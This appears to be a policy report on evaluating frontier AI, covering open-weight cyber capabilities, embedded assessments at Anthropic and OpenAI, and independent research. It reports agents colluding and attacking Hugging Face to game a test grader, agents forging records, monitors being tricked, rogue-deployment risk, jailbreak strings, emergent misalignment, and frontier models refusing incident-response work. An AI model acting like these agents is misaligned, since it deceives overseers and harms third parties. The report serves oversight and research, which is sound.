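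Because GLM-5.3's weights were public, other organisations could run their own tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October and found that the model was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news article. Irregular gave the model 13 multi-stage attacks to carry out on simulated networks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. These testers would have needed the developer's consent to test a closed-weight model at the same depth.

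### How far behind are open models?

The gap between open and closed models matters to governments because it gives defenders time. A new hacking ability usually appears first in a closed-weight model, whose developer can restrict who uses it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Anthropic believes has similarly strong abilities.

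UK AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those needing an expert with ten years' experience. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI put less trust in this result because it had few simulated networks to test on. It also thought its method slightly underestimated open models, since it had not tried to maximise their performance.

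The research organisation Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the frontier in general ability since January. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later placed GLM-5.3's cyber ability where the closed-weight frontier had been six or seven months earlier.

| Who measured it | Model | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
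| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

These figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Months are also an awkward unit, because the same difference in score can correspond to different lengths of time. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, but its average gap in score was about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Still, all of these estimates are under a year, and a hospital can easily take a year to replace old software.

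Lower prices narrow the gap further for some attackers. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for about two weeks while it assessed the model's security and strengthened the safeguards. Selected partners got access first. Z.ai's test results gave it reason to be careful. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that, by Z.ai's figures, the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, slightly above Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. It was weaker at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench to Mythos 5's 78.0%. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing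 consultancy, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

Staged release can work well for open-weight models. While the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer has all the controls of a closed-weight release and can still decide not to publish the weights. Defenders can use this time to find and fix software flaws with the model. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The developer loses little from the delay if customers can pay to use the model in the meantime.

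The weakness of Z.ai's version is that all the protection was temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws. Z.ai planned to keep its most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Anthropic's results a month later suggest that two weeks of work on the safeguards achieved little, though a neutral tester should replicate those results.

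Two weeks is also too short for a proper inspection. CAISI needed 22 days for GLM-5.2, even with the weights on its own servers. CAISI and UK AISI had one week for Kimi K3 and got results from a handful of tests. Z.ai chose the length of the delay, the partners and the standard for going ahead, so an outsider could not tell what result, if any, would have stopped the release.

A stronger version would keep the two stages but change what happens between them. Suppose a developer and a testing institute agree in February on a set of tests and on which results would postpone publication of the weights, such as the model taking over a simulated network with active defenders. On 1 March, the developer launches the model on its own servers and gives the institute a confidential copy of the weights. The institute has 20 working days, until 29 March, to run the tests. If none of those results occurs,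 the developer publishes the weights on 30 March. The developer would have to trust the institute with the weights for only four weeks, and anyone who stole them would have them only shortly before the public did.

### Should governments inspect weights before publication?

The main argument for making inspection compulsory is that it can prevent harm only before the weights are published. Defenders may not be able to catch up afterwards, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot, as Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters. Yet The Next Web reported that the White House's testing framework covers certain closed-weight models and no open ones. Reviewing only closed models would be odd, because those are the ones a developer can still repair after release. Axios reported in August that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open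 models.

Existing and proposed legal thresholds would also miss some open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. That is a little over half the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk and ends its open-source exemption, though the Commission can also designate models below that amount. It is about a seventeenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Newer open models may have used more computing power, but a rule based on what a model can do would still be safer than one based on how much computing power was used to train it.

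The most practical objection is that a law in Washington or London would make American companies wait for inspectors while Chinese competitors published freely and took their customers. Something like this may already be happening. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that open models become more attractive as the United States restricts its own, and says GLM-5.2 can cost as little as a quarter as much to use as comparable American models.

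On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, adaptable and good. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The chairs called this adoption a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also wanted more American open models, which a slow inspection process would discourage.

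The committee chairs were worried about companies that depend on a Chinese model. A ban for contractors would address that, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading the same model to attack those companies. Inspection can help with both problems if inspectors test for different things in each case. For example, a company that builds on GLM-5.2 needs to know whether someone could hijack the model, and CAISI found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried succeeded. Resistance to hijacking doesn't protect the victims of a criminal who runs the model himself.

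A broad rule would also hurt people who work on safety and security. Researchers use open weights for safety work that no closed-weight developer would allow. If every altered version of a model needed its own inspection, a university group that publishes a new one each month would have to stop. Companies also use open weights to respond to attacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate, because the safeguards on American frontier models had caused them to refuse. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, though Papadatos thinks this is overstated.

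In the United States, a developer could also challenge the rule as a restriction on speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are long lists of numbers that people can't read the way they read source code, so a court might treat them differently.

Most of these objections are weaker if the rule is narrow. An inspection before publication is worth the delay only when a model is much better at something dangerous than the models people can already download. Few university projects would ever reach that threshold. GLM-5.3 clearly would have, but Kimi K2 Thinking would not, because it was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model.

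The objection about foreign developers remains. China's government is best placed to inspect Z.ai's next model before publication, but its existing reviews of chatbots focus mostly on other risks. It still has a reason to inspect for this one, because Chinese hospitals and power companies also run vulnerable software, and anyone who wants to attack them can download GLM-5.3.

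## What have research organisations learned from working inside AI companies?

Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can test it thoroughly, but they can't learn from the weights how Z.ai's staff use the model or whether anyone in the company monitors what it does. Evaluators who test a closed-weight model through an interface have the same problem. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, so they can test its internal systems, read its records and question its staff. Evaluators working this way at Anthropic found weaknesses that the company didn't know about. But companies have kept much of the evidence out of the evaluators' published reports.

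### What tests through an interface miss

The model that did most to cause the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A government that tested only models awaiting release would have missed it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

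AI companies use agents to write code, run experiments and help train other models, sometimes with fewer restrictions than the public versions have. Other AI models monitor what the agents do and flag anything suspicious. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of this agent activity went unmonitored. But Charnock and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by researchers at GovAI, that the monitors reading agents' reasoning did not run on the cyber tests in which the incident began. If agents took ten million actions a day, 0.1% would be 10,000 actions, and those could be the most dangerous. Someone inside the company can find such a gap by asking which activity the monitors skip, while an outsider can't discover it by sending prompts to a model.

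Tests of a finished model can also miss what happened during training. While OpenAI was training o3, the rate at which the model wrote about being tested rose from 2% to more than 20%. A model may later stop writing this down, so the finished version can look better than an earlier one. Embedded evaluators can test versions that the company saved during training.

If a company built a copy of its internal systems for evaluators to test remotely, the copy would soon be out of date, because the company changes its agents' tools and permissions all the time. Evaluators could not easily check that the copy was accurate, either. Working on the premises can also be safer for the company, for the same reasons as testing in a supervised room.

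### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access to the system, and its staff answered his questions. This exercise was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

METR (2026) reports that Rein found several new weaknesses. The monitoring missed some of the agents' activity, and he could reliably trick the monitors into overlooking harmful actions. Anthropic fixed one of the gaps in less than 24 hours, but Rein suspected that agents could still find about 5 to 20 basic flaws. METR judged that none of the weaknesses he found severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work.

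Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but not every attack. He was confident partly because the models lacked knowledge of how the system worked. He showed them 16 good and 16 bad ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls and asked which were which. The best model was right 59% of the time, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. A human researcher got about 90% right on 12 of the same questions. Rein thought that models trained on the system's code could carry out serious attacks without being caught. His conclusion therefore applied to the models that existed in March and might not hold for a new model, even if the monitoring stayed the same.

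Rein worked alone for three weeks and examined only part of one system, so he could not cover much. For example, the published account gives no sign that he assessed whether staff responded quickly enough to the monitors' warnings. He wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic, and METR shared a redacted version with only some of its own staff.

In May, two months before the July attack on Hugging Face, the public learned more from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which also drew on non-public information from Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not yet have made such a deployment very hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

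### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach on 29 July, about two weeks after the attack. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, so they spent six days there in all. They agreed to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part?
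- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to hide their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test they were taking contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach extended, or whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. A regulator would probably have started with those questions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7–13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records it reviewed were from 7 July or later. The agreement also did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

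#### What the investigators found

The agents were taking a hacking test that mistakenly included some impossible tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they were looking for ways to fool the program that scored the test, and attacked the company mainly to learn how that program worked. They joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

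The investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done but could not test whether it would do something worse in other circumstances. They also had to ask OpenAI for records instead of searching its systems themselves.

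OpenAI was generous with those records. For the first two visits it provided about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set, from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. On the third visit the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name, not a stage in one of the agents' projects as they had thought. The name usually referred to an agent that issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They might have missed the mistake if the investigation had ended after two days.

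#### How sure METR was

The two sets contained about 1,300 different transcripts, many of them millions of words long. Each of the three investigators would have had to read about 72 a day to finish in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. It also made mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart, and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying.

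METR was most confident in its broad account of what had happened. It tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that it had just over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. But about 7% of the transcripts contained false records that agents had created to disguise what they were doing. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, though it couldn't rule out that agents had successfully altered other records. METR says it understands this incident less well than simpler ones that people could investigate by hand.

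OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times in their private report, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except for removals disclosed in the report. METR took no payment for the work, though it admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions.

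OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike, a commercial security company, to check the main findings of its own investigation and advise on improvements.

### What the autumn agreements allow

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but the agreements that followed were quite different. Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had begun work there (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

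A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. TMTPost's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*, a Chinese news report, reports that the agreements let assessors consult internal models, source code and training data, but that each assessor must stay within an agreed scope.

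| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it manages them | Separate topics for each assessor |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Internal material relevant to the agreed topic |
| Duration | Ongoing, as Amodei promised | Pilots, such as four months for Apollo Research and six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor publishes independently |
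| Redaction | Anthropic can remove some sensitive information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Delay | METR published its first reports three weeks after the announcement | OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the broader of the two OpenAI pilots in the table. Six evaluators will look for signs that models try to undermine the methods OpenAI uses to control them or their successors. They will examine whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the narrower pilot, in which Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

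NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilots much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that they fall short of Altman's promise, but considers the assessors credible and their investigations valuable. OpenAI says the pilots meet its commitments under the September White House accord, which are separate from Altman's promise.

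The criticism of access is fair, but limiting each assessor to one topic has some advantages. Four groups with different skills may notice things that one would miss, and a team with a precise question is more likely to answer it within six weeks. However, the limit makes unexpected findings harder to pursue. If Transluce's staff came across badly protected model weights while reviewing tests for deception, they might need OpenAI's permission to investigate.

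#### Redaction in practice

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November, both about AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. Nobody without access to Anthropic's private data could have made this judgement with much confidence, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish it.

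The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a company can remove even when it has no veto. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

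Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from these reports. In September, Amodei had proposed allowing companies to redact only information that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else. This narrower rule might have made little difference here, because details of how a company speeds up its research are commercially sensitive.

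#### Commercial evaluators

Anthropic is also using commercial evaluators, and in September it chose Accenture, a large consulting company, to test its models and their safeguards. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). No research organisation has announced anything on that scale. Anthropic will pay Accenture but says that shared or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators, so adding evaluators may not produce much more public evidence.

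### GovAI's seven questions

Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Charnock and colleagues suggest settling seven questions before an assessment begins:

| Question | Main options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can do; whether models behave as intended | At least all three |
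| How should they gather evidence? | Testing systems; talking to staff; reading records | All of these, with the access of comparable employees |
| How long should they stay? | A fixed period; until they finish; permanently | Permanently |
| When should they visit? | By arrangement; on a schedule; after an incident; unannounced | Continuous work, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
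| What should the contract cover? | Access; security; independence; legal protection | All of these, agreed in advance |
| What should they publish? | Nothing; the fact that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who should hear serious concerns? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board; a government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually a government |

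The early assessments met few of these recommendations. METR's work at Anthropic in March covered only part of the first area, monitoring. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tested the limits on what agents can do, which matter most when monitoring fails. Testing those limits would require access to some of a company's most sensitive security arrangements, so companies may resist.

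The case for permanent evaluators is that a company's systems change too fast for occasional visitors to keep up. Permanent evaluators could also begin an investigation at once, as examiners at the largest banks can, without first negotiating a contract. This has some value for the company too. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But a permanent team at every frontier developer would take scarce evaluators away from other testing. Until there are more evaluators, Charnock and colleagues would accept regular visits that last until the work is finished.

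Evaluators would keep control of their reports and state whether any redactions affected the conclusions. The company would publish a plan for each recommendation it accepted and give reasons for rejecting others. Some companies might be more willing to take part if they could cancel publication after seeing the findings, but Charnock and colleagues recommend against giving them that power, which would let them publish only good results.

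#### When should evaluators tell a government?

METR's public account of its March work describes no formal procedure for handling a refusal by Anthropic to fix a serious weakness. Charnock and colleagues want companies to name a senior employee who must respond to evaluators' concerns, and to let evaluators take serious or unresolved ones to the board. If a concern is particularly serious or unresolved and the company's own procedures have failed, they would have evaluators write a largely unredacted report for a government body named in the contract. This could happen, for instance, if the company may have broken the law or there is an imminent threat to safety.

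Charnock and colleagues present this as an improvement to make soon, not as part of their minimum. They worry that fewer companies will volunteer if evaluators can report them to officials. But going to the board first could waste time. If evaluators discovered on a Friday night that a company's agents were attacking a hospital, they should not have to wait for a board meeting on Monday. A contract could let them contact the government immediately in an emergency and keep the slower procedure for disagreements about, say, the quality of a monitoring system.

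### What policymakers can learn

Suppose an official wants to know how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR can share its conclusions and say which ones depend on redacted evidence, but it can't hand over that evidence without Anthropic's permission. This is a serious limitation because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently, but the official can't get a second opinion.

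The agreed scope of an investigation can also leave some of officials' questions unanswered. The investigators at OpenAI could describe how the agents had cooperated, but could not say whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, because they had not examined them. Apollo Research has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work at OpenAI. Officials can use such an explanation to see which questions nobody outside the company has investigated. Without one, readers could easily mistake a favourable report on a narrow subject for approval of the whole company.

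Officials with legal powers may be able to get more. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a confidentiality agreement might not protect an AI evaluator's report either. Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts should require evaluators to warn the company of such a demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive details confidential. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers' reports would go straight to the Commerce Department, so no court order would be needed.

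## What evidence can research organisations give policymakers without a company's permission?

METR and Apollo Research got inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies invited them. Without an invitation, a research organisation can still study a product anyone can use, run experiments on an open-weight model, analyse figures others have published, or read companies' documents closely. The company can't redact the findings, though it may close the researchers' accounts. Legislators have used some of this work, but it reveals little about what a company does before it releases a model.

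### Counting Grok's images

In late December 2025, more and more people on the social network X were asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, collected 50,000 requests and 20,000 images from the week beginning 25 December, without filtering for any kind of content. It reported in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

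A policy brief later that month, AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), reports that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to somebody else, and that simple requests were enough to produce sexualised images. Nobody had to get around a safeguard, so xAI could not blame determined attackers. AI Forensics also checked newer images to see how the company had responded. The share showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January, which suggests that X had added some safeguards, but people could still use Grok to make sexualised images on 20 January.

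The original AI Forensics (2026) report made no claims beyond its data and gave no opinion on whether X had broken the law. Its most alarming and least certain figure comes from a Google AI model, which judged that 2% of the images, or about 400, showed someone aged 18 or younger. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the images that showed no one that young, about half of the 400 would be mistakes.

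Other researchers made their own counts. Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes, found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 in a day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British-American non-profit, estimated three million in less than two weeks, according to Dutch News' *EU parliament calls for ban on AI nudity-generating apps* (2026). That is more than 210,000 a day. The two counts may have used different definitions, but they are close enough to show a legislator that sexualised images were being generated on a huge scale.

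The figures became less reliable as others repeated them. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) gave 6,700 as the total for 5–6 January and credited it to AI Forensics. This was apparently Oh's hourly figure, so the article understated the total by a factor of 24.

Studies like these were possible only because X published what Grok produced. Most conversations with AI products are private, so to do a similar study of ChatGPT, researchers would have to write the requests themselves. They would learn what the product can be made to do, but not how often people ask for it.

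### Account bans and a safe harbour

Researchers who write harmful requests themselves usually break the company's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. An artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem lost his account several times without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and researchers may need the same account for all their other work. Some choose milder subjects to avoid trouble, which may leave the most dangerous behaviour least studied.

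Researchers also risk being sued. In the United States, a company could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a section of copyright law that forbids getting around technical protections. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

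Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises to researchers acting in good faith. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days, and stop if they came across anyone's private data. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, although Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time gave them that role.

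The second promise is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts. A university or non-profit could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could let suspended researchers appeal through a transparent process, ideally with independent reviewers.

The obvious objection is that criminals would pretend to be researchers. This is a weak objection to the legal promise, because a court could later examine what the person had done. It is a stronger objection to the technical promise, because an automatic system has to decide within seconds whether to block a request for malware. Neither promise would protect anyone from criminal law, and only a government can solve that problem. In some countries, a researcher who asked Grok for sexual images of children to see whether it would refuse could be committing a crime, whatever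 xAI had agreed to.

The idea has had some success with companies. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though the scope remained unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). In January 2026 the security company HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. CyberScoop reported that companies adopting it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does. But a company with something to hide can decline to adopt it.

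The EU's code of practice contains similar protection. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. They also promise to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, but each developer decides whose application to accept.

Researchers asked for an exemption from the copyright rule so that they could study generative AI. The US Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024, on the advice of the Copyright Office, which thought the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms and account controls.

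Companies still close accounts by mistake. On 23 October 2026 OpenAI banned a security researcher who had used its services while studying the software in his own Samsung television, and he lost about $500 of credit. OpenAI apologised and restored the account 11 days later, after many people complained online, according to the Chinese news report *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (凤凰网, 2026). Although he was using the model rather than testing it, a company's automatic checks could also wrongly ban a safety researcher who has a smaller audience.

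### Open-weight models as stand-ins

A company cannot cut off a researcher's access to an open-weight model running on the researcher's own computer. Researchers run many experiments on these models to learn about closed ones, and the value of those experiments to policymakers depends on whether the results also hold for closed models.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues retrained models, including the closed-weight GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. They then asked the models questions unrelated to code. The retrained GPT-4o gave malicious or extreme answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class, so the deception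 seems to have mattered more than the code.

The GPT-4o experiment shows policymakers that a small amount of bad training data can change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the data. Outsiders could retrain GPT-4o through a service OpenAI sold, but they could not study its internal workings. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B showed the same effect more weakly. Other researchers then reproduced it in much smaller open models and studied their internal workings, and OpenAI later found it in more of its own models. The experiment can't show whether any company has such data in its training set. The weaker effect in Qwen also suggests that a percentage measured on one model is a poor estimate for another.

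Results about safeguards carry over less reliably from one model to another. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used the weights of open models to calculate strings of characters that made those models answer harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-3.5 most of the time but worked on Claude 2 only about 2% of the time. Each company trains and filters its models differently, so a policymaker can't judge one company's safeguards from another's.

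Open models used as stand-ins for closed ones are also out of date. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models can complete tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can. If a team chooses the best open model in January and publishes in July, its results describe roughly what closed models could do ten months before publication. This delay matters little for basic findings about how training works, but a lot for claims about hacking. If the open model can do something dangerous, the best closed models probably can too, but its failure is little evidence that they can't.

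### Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the dispute using only public evidence, and treats finding flaws in software and writing exploits for them as separate abilities.

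Epoch AI measured exploitation by combining scores from about 15 benchmarks into a single scale, then fitted a line to the progress of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

The review also explained why the sceptics had seen no difference. Some of the published results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which performed similarly to GPT-5.5. On several older benchmarks, both models scored near the maximum, so the tests could not distinguish them.

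The model's ability to find flaws was harder to assess because every suitable public benchmark had become too easy. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, many of which had used the model. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so people were also searching much more. If an organisation spends three times as much on searching and finds three times as many flaws, the new model may be no better than the old one.

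One case suggested that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had used several AI tools to look for flaws before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, and that its main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

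This distinction is useful to officials because, if AI has become much better at exploiting known flaws, organisations need to install updates faster. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the research organisation IAPS, told policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action. Epoch AI's review helps them decide which actions are urgent.

A review of public data is limited by what others publish. Epoch AI could not include Mythos Preview's Cooling Tower simulation result in its scale because UK AISI had not reported how many steps the model completed on average. Epoch AI also had to read some scores off charts. For one benchmark, it assumed that 65% of the tasks were solvable, based on an estimate from the benchmark's creators, though the exact figure hardly affected the overall result.

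### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers can also learn from what companies leave out of their documents. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by academics at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton, scores companies on 100 items they could disclose, such as how much computing power they used for training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Seven submitted reports on themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered the information themselves. AI agents helped with the search, and people checked everything the agents found.

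| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. They often published test results but seldom gave enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. The same gap made GLM-5.3's success at finding flaws hard to interpret.

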